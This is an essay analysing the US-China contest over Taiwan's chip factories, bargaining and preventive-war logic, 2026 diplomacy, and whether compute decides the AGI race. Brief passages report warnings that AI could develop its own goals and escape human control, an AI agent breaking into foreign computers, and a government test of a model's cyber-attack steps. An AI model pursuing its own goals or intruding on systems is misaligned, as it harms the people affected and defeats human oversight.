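China would use naval exercises to cut the cost of the stake in TSMC by more than half, to about $153 billion. TSMC is worth far more today than in the scenario, but the same method could still save Beijing hundreds of billions of dollars.

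Collins and Erickson think this is unlikely but dangerous enough to prepare for. They fear that Beijing would stop TSMC from investing in Arizona and steer new factories towards China. Beijing could also keep selling chips to American companies, which would then argue against any confrontation.

The sale would be difficult. TSMC's chairman doesn't own 51% of the company, so he couldn't sell that stake. When Collins and Erickson wrote, American investors held 41% of the shares traded in Taiwan and a larger portion of those traded in New York. Collins and Erickson suggest that American authorities could invalidate purchases made under duress. Taiwan's government could also do what Britain did with Rolls-Royce and take a "golden share", which would let it veto a takeover.

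These measures would help against a purchase of TSMC, but Beijing may not need to buy the company. If Chinese customs decided which chips could leave Taiwan, Beijing could direct much of TSMC's output while shareholders kept their shares. Shareholders might even prefer this to selling at a terrible price.

### Why both sides could want a deal and not reach one

The bargaining theory of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in its best-known form, starts from the fact that wars are expensive. Suppose the United States and China dispute something worth 1 in total. China's chance of winning a war is p, and the costs of fighting, on the same scale, are c for China and d for the United States. China expects p − c from a war, and the United States expects 1 − p − d. Both would prefer a deal that gave China any share x for which:

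p − c < x < p + d

Suppose China and its opponent each have an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose the equivalent of 20% of the disputed stakes by fighting. Both should then prefer any deal that gives China between 30% and 70% of the stakes. The range widens as the losses from fighting grow. Both sides would suffer very large losses in a war over Taiwan, so in theory there should be many deals they would both accept.

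Washington and Beijing might still fight, partly because each side hides information. If an American developer were close to AGI, Washington would value the next year's chips very highly, but saying so would encourage Beijing to demand more. Beijing would also want to appear more willing to fight than it was. Each could then overestimate how much the other would give up.

A worse problem is that neither side can guarantee its future behaviour. Suppose control over Taiwan is worth 1 in this decade and 1 in the next, and a war now would settle both. If China has a 70% chance of winning and loses 0.2 from the fighting, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 from war now. But suppose the United States builds AGI before the next decade, which cuts China's chance of winning a later war to 10%. China could then no longer gain by fighting, so the United States would have no need to keep making concessions.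 The most China could count on from a deal would be full control for the first decade, worth 1. Because that is less than 1.2, China would choose war now, even though a lasting compromise would be better for both sides.

These numbers are invented, and 70% may overstate China's chances. At 50%, China would expect only 0.8 from war, so a deal could work, but only if China got most of what it wanted immediately. This suggests that if Beijing expected to be weaker later, it would ask for immediate delivery of chips and machines in a crisis, because Washington could withdraw a licence afterwards.

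The United States would have similar doubts about China. It couldn't take back chips it had delivered, and Beijing could announce new customs rules with 48 hours' notice. Freymann writes that Washington "cannot trust" Beijing to let Taiwan export its AI chips freely forever. A deal that gave China a third of TSMC's output would also strengthen China's AI industry, perhaps enough for Beijing to demand better terms a few years later.

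The two sides could reduce this problem by trading in small steps. Each month, China would let a set number of chips reach the United States, and Washington would approve a set number for Chinese buyers. If either side cheated, the other would lose one month's worth of chips and stop trading. This would work as long as both expected to gain from many more months of trade. If one side thought AGI was only a few months away, it would have little future trade to protect and a strong reason to cheat, so the deal would be most likely to fail when compute mattered most.

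### The diplomatic record of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. At the first summit, in Beijing, Xi called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations" and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict, as Hsiao recounts for the Council on Foreign Relations. The two governments also agreed in May to follow up on AI safety.

US and Chinese teams held talks on AI in September alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks candid and constructive. Later that month, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. The channel is meant for cases such as an AI agent breaking into another country's computers. Public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen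 after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

US and Chinese military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. Better communication could help in a quarantine, when a collision between two ships might be mistaken for an attack. But UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. China might cut contact again during a crisis, when the channel would be needed.

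The third summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its new limits on Chinese access to AI chips. Xi told Trump that the United States should do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks, and the two agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). China's state news agency also reported that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). That has long been American policy. Beijing would much prefer Washington to say it opposes independence, which would be a real concession.

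Arms sales to Taiwan could become another term of a settlement. Trump has said he discussed them with Xi, and a $14 billion package remains stalled. However, experts quoted in ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026) attribute many of the delays to American factories being unable to make enough missiles, partly because of the war in Iran.

None of the published agreements covers chip shipments from Taiwan. The closest precedent is the US-China trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. While it lasts, China is holding back some restrictions on minerals that American industry needs. This gives both countries practice in trading access to supplies for short, renewable periods.

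The truce also shows how little the United States and China trust each other. Washington tightened its chip rules during it, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures within days. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China's suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but a broad agreement on AI still looks remote. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

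### Whether a deal would calm the race

A deal could make the race safer by removing China's fear of falling permanently behind. If Chinese companies could buy good chips from TSMC, Beijing would have less reason to risk a war or sabotage American data centres. China would also depend on Taiwan's factories again, which would restore part of the silicon shield. The two governments could keep talking about AI accidents, which would be almost impossible during a war.

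But a smaller American lead might make the race more intense. With a 10-to-1 advantage in compute, American developers could pause to test a dangerous model and still expect to stay ahead. At 2 to 1, they would be less able to pause, and Chinese developers would have more hope of winning. Whether this outweighed the benefits of a calmer Chinese government would depend on how close AGI was and how much each government knew about the other's progress.

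Opponents of a deal worry more that it would encourage China to use coercion again. If a few weeks of inspections won China millions of chips, it could try again whenever it wanted more. CSIS warns that even a limited quarantine would set a precedent for larger ones. Freymann thinks Japan, South Korea and the Philippines would become vulnerable to similar pressure. Pressure on South Korea would also let Beijing threaten the supply of memory chips.

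How much a deal rewarded coercion would depend on what China kept afterwards. A single sale of older chips, in return for a complete end to the inspections, would strengthen China's AI industry but give Beijing no new leverage over Taiwan. The United States could accept Chinese customs control without losing any chips at first, and a president might not call it a concession. But Beijing could use that control again every year, as Taiwan became steadily less able to defend itself.

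## Whether the AI race makes a Chinese move more likely

A government that expects to be weaker later has a reason to fight now. Some analysts think the AI race puts China in that position, and that Beijing might attack or blockade Taiwan to keep the United States from reaching AGI. For this preventive argument to work, Chinese leaders would have to believe four things:

1. AGI will arrive soon.
2. It will give the United States a decisive advantage over China.
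3. Losing Taiwan's chips would stop the United States, or delay it long enough to matter.
4. A war would cost China less than waiting.

Domino Theory, an English-language news site in Taiwan, published a long version of the argument in early 2026. According to that version, if compute determines AI capability, and AI capability increasingly determines military advantage, China's window to act "may be narrowing". Public evidence supports some of the four beliefs much better than others.

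### Do Chinese leaders expect AGI soon?

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions exploring "pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in the translation quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

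But the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". Commenters in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, point out that Chinese AI plans have used the term since 2017 and that it gets less than half a sentence in the 140-page plan. Under either translation, the line gives no date. The rest of the plan is mostly about using AI. It mentions AI 52 times (VandeHei, 2026, *Inside China's mind on AI*), and Beijing wants AI in use across 90% of the economy by 2030.

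Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" in January but put it alongside quantum computing and biotechnology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). He probably would not rank AI with biotechnology if he expected AGI within three years.

Specialists disagree about whether China is racing to build AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes a government with long-term development goals and little interest in Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). A later article in The Wire China calls this view a misconception exposed in 2026 by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* goes further and describes AGI as a top priority in the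 Party's technology planning.

Some of this disagreement comes from treating Chinese companies and Chinese leaders as one group. The companies want AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". But good models from these companies are weak evidence of what Xi expects. No senior official has publicly predicted AGI within a few years, and Beijing has no known crash programme to build it.

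This may be changing. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, jacquesthibs reports. The article may reflect only the journal's view, and it doesn't call for slowing down. But it introduces into the Party's own literature an idea that the preventive argument depends on.

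Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said in December 2025 that he was glad Beijing did not seem "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI was near and would change everything. He worried about what would happen if that changed, because a country that starts late has to do more to catch up. On this view, the most dangerous moment would come if Chinese leaders suddenly became convinced while China was still far behind.

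### Would they fear an American AGI?

Chinese leaders would probably see falling behind on AGI as a serious threat if they believed AGI was coming. VandeHei writes that both governments think the country with the most powerful AI will hold power, set global standards and win the coming decades. That is a journalist's summary of Chinese thinking, but Xi's speeches suggest something similar. In July 2026 he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

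Chinese officials also worry about threats to the Party. Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, warned in September that AI could serve "cognitive warfare against China" and endanger political security. A government that already sees AI as a tool for undermining it could easily imagine Washington using AGI against it.

Xi has started to talk about loss of control as well. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, he first mentioned that risk specifically for AI, as far as is known, in his speech at the World AI Conference, though it is unclear whether he shares Western worries about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) also describes a darker tone in his July speech to scientists.

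Fear of losing control of AI could make a Chinese move on Taiwan more or less likely. If Chinese leaders thought an American company might build an AI nobody could control, they would have a reason to stop it even if America gained nothing. But they would also have a reason to negotiate, which is what they have done so far. After the Shenzhen summit in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

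### Would a cutoff stop it?

This is the weakest part of the preventive argument, because it conflicts with the belief that AGI is close. If AGI needed no more than the 36 million H100e the United States would already have at the start of 2027, an attack on Taiwan would come too late to prevent it.

If AGI is far away, an attack would come too early, because the United States could rebuild much of its chip supply before AGI arrives. Nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, so Chinese leaders would be starting a war without knowing whether the timing was right.

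China would also still be behind. By the earlier estimates, the United States would have four to eight times as much compute as China two years after a cutoff at the start of 2027. An attack would probably also persuade Washington to treat AGI as a weapon and pool the remaining chips for one developer, so it might slow American AI as a whole but speed up the project China most wanted to stop.

Beijing has less drastic ways to close the gap than a move on Taiwan. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* that the Ministry of State Security has created a team to get around foreign technology controls, partly by helping companies smuggle advanced chips into China, citing unnamed current and former foreign officials. Chen wrote in April that China must master technologies that "cannot be obtained by asking, buying or pleading". Domino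 Theory adds that hackers might be able to disrupt TSMC's production, which would slow American AI without an open attack on Taiwan.

### Would war cost less than waiting?

Suppose an American AGI would cost China D, and a war would cost it W after subtracting whatever China gained by taking Taiwan. Let p be the chance of an American AGI without a war and q the chance after one. War then looks better than waiting if:

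(p − q) × D > W

If a war would cut the chance of an American AGI from 60% to 40%, Beijing would have to consider that AGI more than five times as bad as the war for the war to seem worthwhile. If the war would cut the chance to 10%, the AGI would only have to seem more than twice as bad. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that fear of American AI isn't a sufficient reason for war, because Beijing would also have to think the war would work.

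W could be enormous. Bloomberg Economics estimates that China would lose 11% of its GDP in the first year, and this excludes military losses and the danger to Xi's own position if the invasion failed. US intelligence agencies wrote in March 2026 that Chinese officials recognise that an amphibious invasion would "carry a high risk of failure" (quoted in Liang 2026, *U.S. Intelligence*).

Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan* suggests that China's leaders might accept even a global depression if their country emerged far stronger from it. That is possible, but China would have to end up ahead in AI, which would take years and a huge expansion of its own chip production.

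China could destroy TSMC's factories with missiles, which would be much easier than invading Taiwan. But a strike would still cause most of the economic damage of an invasion and probably start a war with the United States, and it would leave Taiwan outside Beijing's control. Beijing might accept this to delay American AI if it cared mainly about AI rather than about Taiwan.

### Two influential accounts of AI rivalry

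In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. A rival that controlled the system could dominate everyone else, and losing control of it would endanger everyone. They therefore expect other states to sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and attacking its data centres if those failed. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They hope each government will hold back because it knows the others would stop it.

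The argument that the AI race makes a Chinese move on Taiwan more likely assumes that Chinese leaders take superintelligence seriously, can tell when an American project is getting close to it, and would run large risks to stop the project. If all of that is true, data centres are a better target than Taiwan. Sabotaging one can interrupt the training of a particular model, whereas shutting down TSMC mainly affects later models.

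Beijing might still choose Taiwan because bombing a data centre in Texas would be an attack on the American homeland, with an obvious danger of nuclear war. A blockade of Taiwan would be dangerous too, but China could start it gradually and defend it as a domestic matter. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat Taiwan mainly as a weakness in America's chip supply and recommend making AI chips in the United States.

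In the AI 2027 scenario, China's leader is reluctant to bet on AI until the middle of 2026, when he commits fully and begins to nationalise AI research. As the American lead in compute grows, Chinese leaders consider blockading or invading Taiwan. They do neither in the scenario's two endings, although their spies steal an American model.

In the scenario, China's leaders come to believe that AGI is near and that America's lead is dangerous, but they don't choose war. By late 2026, the real Chinese government had announced nothing like the scenario's nationalisation. The closest equivalent may be the Central Science and Technology Commission, a secretive Party body that, according to Buckley and Barnes, coordinates the effort to overcome Western technology restrictions.

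### What the silicon shield was supposed to do

The journalist Craig Addison described the silicon shield in 2000, when China was negotiating to join the World Trade Organization and its military was not equipped to take Taiwan. According to Domino Theory, Addison thought Taiwan was safe because the United States, Japan and Europe would not let China cut off their supply of Taiwanese computer hardware.

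The phrase now also covers China's own need for Taiwan's chips, which gives China a reason not to attack or blockade the island. Export controls have weakened that reason by restricting China's access to the chips, while the AI boom has given the United States more reason to defend Taiwan.

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery and has lived in Taipei on and off for two decades, was worried about this long before the AI boom. In 2020, when the United States barred Huawei from having chips made at TSMC, he warned that cutting China off would make TSMC a weaker deterrent to a Chinese move against Taiwan. He returned to the subject in February 2025 in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*.

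Thompson argues that Beijing has had good reason to be patient because its military and industrial position improves every year, but that American AI could reverse this. If the United States were developing AI with military uses while China was cut off from good chips, waiting would weaken China's position, so Beijing would do better to act sooner. He repeated the point in Stratechery in January 2026 and added that Chinese missiles could destroy the source of America's chips without an invasion.

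Thompson proposes making China depend on Taiwan again. Washington would let Chinese companies, including Huawei, have their chips made at TSMC and buy Nvidia's best chips, but it would tighten the ban on chipmaking equipment so that Chinese factories couldn't replace TSMC. The United States would also subsidise factories for older kinds of chips at home and help Intel find customers. Thompson admits that this would "unleash China in terms of AI" and calls some of his own ideas "downright dangerous".

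Export controls change China's incentives, and American officials rarely say so. But a plan to keep China dependent on foreign chips needs Beijing to accept that dependence. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, and in November they banned American AI chips from state-funded data centres. Chinese commentators have called the chips "sugar-coated bullets", a phrase from Mao's time for tempting offers that leave the recipient weaker. By July 2026 Beijing was considering its own limits on the use of foreign foundries.

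Thompson answers that Chinese companies would choose better chips if they could, whatever their government preferred. He may be right about the companies, but Beijing can overrule them. China could also buy chips for several years and attack once it had a large stock.

Paul Triolo, an analyst cited in Domino Theory, supports part of Thompson's case. He argues that the controls have made China develop its own chipmaking equipment faster than expected, and that relaxing them may be the only way to slow that development. Washington moved closer to Thompson's position when it approved H200 sales in December 2025, but it sharply tightened the controls with its new rule in November 2026.

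The controls have not removed China's whole stake in Taiwan's chip factories, though. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is still far more exposed to chip shocks than America's, which gives Beijing a strong economic reason to leave the factories alone. The controls have reduced that stake most in AI, so it would do least to restrain a Chinese leader who cared about AI above everything else.

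### Does moving factories to America weaken Taiwan's protection?

Many people in Taiwan fear that once America can make its own chips, it will care less about defending the island. Polls cited by Domino Theory find that a majority believe moving chip production abroad weakens the silicon shield, and that more than 80% see TSMC's American investments as a result of US pressure.

Taiwan's leaders have responded by playing down the silicon shield. President Lai Ching-te told AFP in February 2026 that American support for Taiwan is older than the chip industry's importance and rests on American law and long-standing commitments. His deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, said he is "not a true believer in the silicon shield" and argues that Taiwan mattered before semiconductors because of its geography and democracy. Both men have reason to sound relaxed because they have to defend a trade deal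 that sends factories abroad, but American commitments to Taiwan do predate TSMC's dominance.

US officials say closer ties will protect Taiwan by "hardwiring" its industry into the American economy. This argument is plausible while most production stays on the island, as TSMC's plans suggest it will, but it weakens as new factories make the United States less dependent on Taiwan.

Under the preventive argument, reshoring chip production would reduce any AI-related reason for China to attack Taiwan, because American AI would be less vulnerable. Much of the Taiwanese debate leaves out this effect. Reshoring could also make the United States less willing to fight for Taiwan, and which effect is larger depends on why Beijing would attack. Reshoring would mostly make Taiwan less safe if Beijing's motive were political. If Beijing wanted to stop American AGI, Taiwan would be safer once reshoring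 was complete, but Beijing would have a reason to attack before then.

### Beijing's political aims

China's pressure on Taiwan began long before the race to AGI. In August 2022 its military held its largest exercises around the island in decades, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. The exercises came two months before the first broad American controls on AI chips and more than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Beijing usually explains its exercises as responses to arms sales, Taiwan's domestic politics and supposed steps towards independence.

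US intelligence agencies wrote in their 2026 threat assessment that China keeps the option of force to achieve unification and to counter what it sees as American efforts to use Taiwan to contain its rise, according to Focus Taiwan's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). China's leaders say they need unification to achieve "national rejuvenation" by 2049. The agencies expect Beijing to consider factors such as its military's readiness, Taiwanese politics and the chance of American intervention before deciding whether to use force, but AI is not among the examples they published.

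Chinese leaders might see chip controls and American support for Taiwan as parts of one effort to contain China, even if they had never thought about AGI. The AI race could then add to their political motive for moving against Taiwan, and worsen a crisis by making them feel more encircled.

Some Chinese statements link chips to the use of force. In a May 2022 speech, Chen Wenling, then an economist at an influential state think tank, said China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions. The day after Trump and Xi met in South Korea in 2025, the Chinese embassy in Washington posted on social media that a Chinese satellite system could observe Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters. Domino Theory reads this as a threat to Taiwan's chip industry, although the embassy formally addressed it to "separatist forces". These two statements are weak evidence of a plan, but they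 suggest that some people in Beijing see the factories as a source of leverage.

### The American assessment of 2027

The agencies also judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timetable for unification. Liang notes that this contradicts a common reading of a remark by William Burns, then director of the CIA, who said in 2023 that Xi had told his military to be ready to invade by 2027. Burns's remark is compatible with the agencies' judgment, because a military can prepare for a war that its government hasn't decided to start. The Pentagon likewise said in late 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026).

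The public assessment deserves some weight because the agencies have intelligence that outside analysts lack. But it does not explain how they reached their conclusion, as The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) points out, and it appeared while Trump was taking a friendlier tone towards Beijing. The National Interest (2026) criticizes it for hedging on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis.

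The judgement also covers only an invasion in 2027, based on current plans. A quarantine that year would not contradict it, and plans could change if Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI was near. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, left the sentence about 2027 out of her opening statement to the Senate. She said that China was building the ability to seize Taiwan by force but probably preferred to create the conditions for peaceful unification (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*).

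### Forecasts of an invasion or a blockade

On Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet with play money, prices in late 2025 implied about a 22% chance that China would invade Taiwan by the end of 2027 and about 37% before 2030. These markets appear to count only a full invasion, not a blockade or the seizure of a small island.

The prices are a year old, and no invasion happened in that year. If the risk implied by the first price was spread evenly over the period, the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 is now about 12%. The same adjustment lowers the chance before 2030 to about 29%. These figures only adjust the old prices for the time that has passed. They don't account for the intelligence assessment, which should lower the 2027 figure further. People betting play money may also overestimate the chance of a dramatic event.

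Forecasts of a blockade are harder to use. Other markets gave higher chances for conflicts short of an invasion, but a "limited conflict" could be anything from a brief exchange of fire to a closure of every port. Even a market specifically about a blockade would depend on how its rules defined one, since the smaller quarantine that CSIS described might count under only some definitions.

None of these prices shows how much of the risk of war comes from AI and how much from the dispute over sovereignty. Most of it probably comes from the sovereignty dispute, because that exists whether or not Chinese leaders expect AGI. If they came to expect AGI soon, the AI race could quickly add to the risk, and outsiders might not learn that their view had changed until Beijing acted on it.

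## Whether a lead in compute decides who reaches AGI first

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months, despite America's sevenfold lead in compute. But a cutoff would change some of the reasons the gap is small.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into a Capabilities Index. It finds that every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

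The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimated in May that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. CAISI fixed its list in advance and included some private tests, which developers had less chance to prepare for. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda, but CAISI's estimate is close to Epoch's average.

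CAISI scores models the way some exams score students, by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

GPT-5.5's advantage in odds = 10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. When models improve this quickly, a gap of months can mean a large difference in ability. That difference also varies by subject. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one mathematics contest, but 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a test of rewriting software in another programming language.

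Other measures make the race look almost even. Stanford's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global (2026). Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. Bloomberg Intelligence compared a new DeepSeek model's score of 81.1 on the LiveBench test with 83.4 for an Anthropic model. These percentages deserve less weight than the estimates in months, because good and very good models get similar scores on a fairly easy test.

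Rankings also change with every release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the same index and the best American model 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the gap could now be as long as nine months. In June, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, estimated it at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That range is a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026.

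### Why seven times the compute buys so few months

Much of the explanation is that compute has been growing so fast. OpenAI's has roughly quadrupled each year. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of a rival's compute will have as much as the rival has today in:

log 7 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.4 years

A sevenfold compute advantage is therefore worth about 17 months. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years. It is unclear why Chinese developers trail by six to nine months instead of 17.

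Distillation from American models is one likely reason. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its models linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits its own changes to the model's design.

Distillation might also explain why Chinese models are weaker in some subjects than others, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. A developer that learns from a rival's answers would have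 trouble copying skills that the rival's public models refuse to demonstrate.

Chinese developers also save compute by using published methods and inventing their own. Kimi K3 has a design feature that reportedly makes training about 25% more efficient, according to Rhodium Group's August 2026 study, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. They have also trained some of their best models on American chips rented abroad, which national compute totals for China leave out.

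The last reason is that American companies use much of their compute for work other than research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving customers. That left perhaps 870,000 H100e for research and training at the end of the year. China had about 1.8 million H100e in all, including smuggled chips. A Chinese developer that used a quarter of that compute purely for research would have had about half as much research compute as OpenAI. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares a country with little compute to one with few factory production lines, which can still make one excellent product but can't make many products or sell them widely.

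A war over Taiwan would weaken most of these factors, so today's small gap is a poor guide to the gap after a cutoff. American companies would presumably block Chinese users, which would make distillation much harder. Chinese developers would lose their rented chips, and American developers would probably publish less. Washington could also move American chips from serving customers to research.

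Late 2026 is a partial test of whether compute decides the race, because American companies have made distillation harder and Washington has restricted rented compute. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of safeguards against distillation. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027. These claims come from unnamed people, and developers often miss deadlines for other reasons. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Lin, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

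### The case that compute decides the race

Barath Harithas's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by CSIS, argues that compute should be the main measure of the competition. It projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million. These figures count chips rather than H100e, so they understate the American lead.

But Harithas thinks national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one developer to keep up. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors, and by the time of the paper the largest American training runs used around 100,000. China could match that, and probably clusters several times larger, by combining smuggled chips, weaker chips designed for the Chinese market, and chips it makes itself. But by 2030 a single frontier model might need millions of chips, and Harithas expects this improvised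 approach to fail at that point because China could no longer find enough.

A cutoff would change this prediction. The number of chips needed to compete rises because American developers keep building bigger clusters, and without Taiwan they would have to stop once they had used up the existing stock. The number would then rise much more slowly, but it would still be high because American developers could assemble several million chips from what they already had. China would have to commit most of its national stock to match them.

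Compute also limits how quickly researchers learn. A lab with fewer chips can try fewer ideas, so its researchers gain less experience and the best ones leave for labs with more chips. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May that China's gaps in talent, models and applications all come from its gap in compute. Liang had an incentive to blame compute, since the investors might pay for more chips, but Alibaba and Zhipu have given the same explanation.

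Compute would matter much more to research if AI systems did the research themselves. RAND describes AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends on how much compute a country has to run them. A country with ten times the compute could run ten times as many, including AI researchers. The US lead in virtual employees might be smaller than its lead in compute, since Chinese developers build models that are cheap to run. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. But lower running costs wouldn't help much if the models couldn't do the hardest work.

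### What could outweigh chips

Better algorithms could let a country do more with fewer chips. If every improvement were as large as the 25% gain in Kimi K3, China would need about nine of them to cancel a sevenfold disadvantage in compute, and it would have to keep all nine from American developers. Keeping them secret would be difficult while Chinese companies release their models for anyone to download and study. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, most advances in one country soon spread to the other or are stolen, so neither side keeps an algorithmic advantage for long.

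A single large breakthrough would be more dangerous for the United States. Harithas expects China to look for algorithms that need far less compute, ways to train one model across distant data centres, and entirely different kinds of chip. China might also hide its successes for a year or two. Nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of such a breakthrough. The side with more compute is more likely to find one because it can run more experiments, but a side short of chips has more reason to look.

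China has a clear advantage in electricity. Rhodium Group estimates that China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, more than double the projected American capacity. Huawei's systems use about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so this would equal roughly 110 gigawatts of data centres with Nvidia chips. That is still ample, and Rhodium says power won't hold China back. But spare electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips, and a cutoff would at first reduce the value of China's advantage because the United States would have few new chips to power.

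The argument from adoption is better, though it concerns who puts AI to use most widely, not who reaches AGI first. Rhodium says American policymakers focus too much on chips and frontier models. China wants AI in use across 70% of its economy by 2027 and has the factories to put it into robots, vehicles and drones. In Rhodium's pessimistic scenario for 2035, the United States has lost the initiative partly because it assumed that leading in frontier models would be enough.

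Adoption matters less if AGI quickly leads to far more capable systems, because a one-year lead could then outweigh any number of robots running older models. Wide adoption also needs a lot of compute, since AI agents can run for hours on a task, and Rhodium expects the chip shortage to hold back China's plans. Adoption could decide who benefits most from AI over the next decade but is unlikely to decide who builds AGI first.

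### Moving existing chips to research

National totals are also misleading because no single developer has all of a country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped American developers together used less than half. A government facing a cutoff could give one project far more compute by reassigning existing chips.

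Suppose OpenAI has 7 million H100e when the cutoff begins in 2027, as its recent growth implies, and uses half of them for research. Suppose also that its research compute would otherwise have kept growing fourfold a year. If the government multiplies its research compute by k, then:

years of lost growth offset = log k ÷ log 4

| Chips used for the project's research | H100e | Increase | Growth offset |
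|---|---|---|---|
| Half of OpenAI's | 3.5 million | None | None |
| All of OpenAI's | 7 million | 2 times | 6 months |
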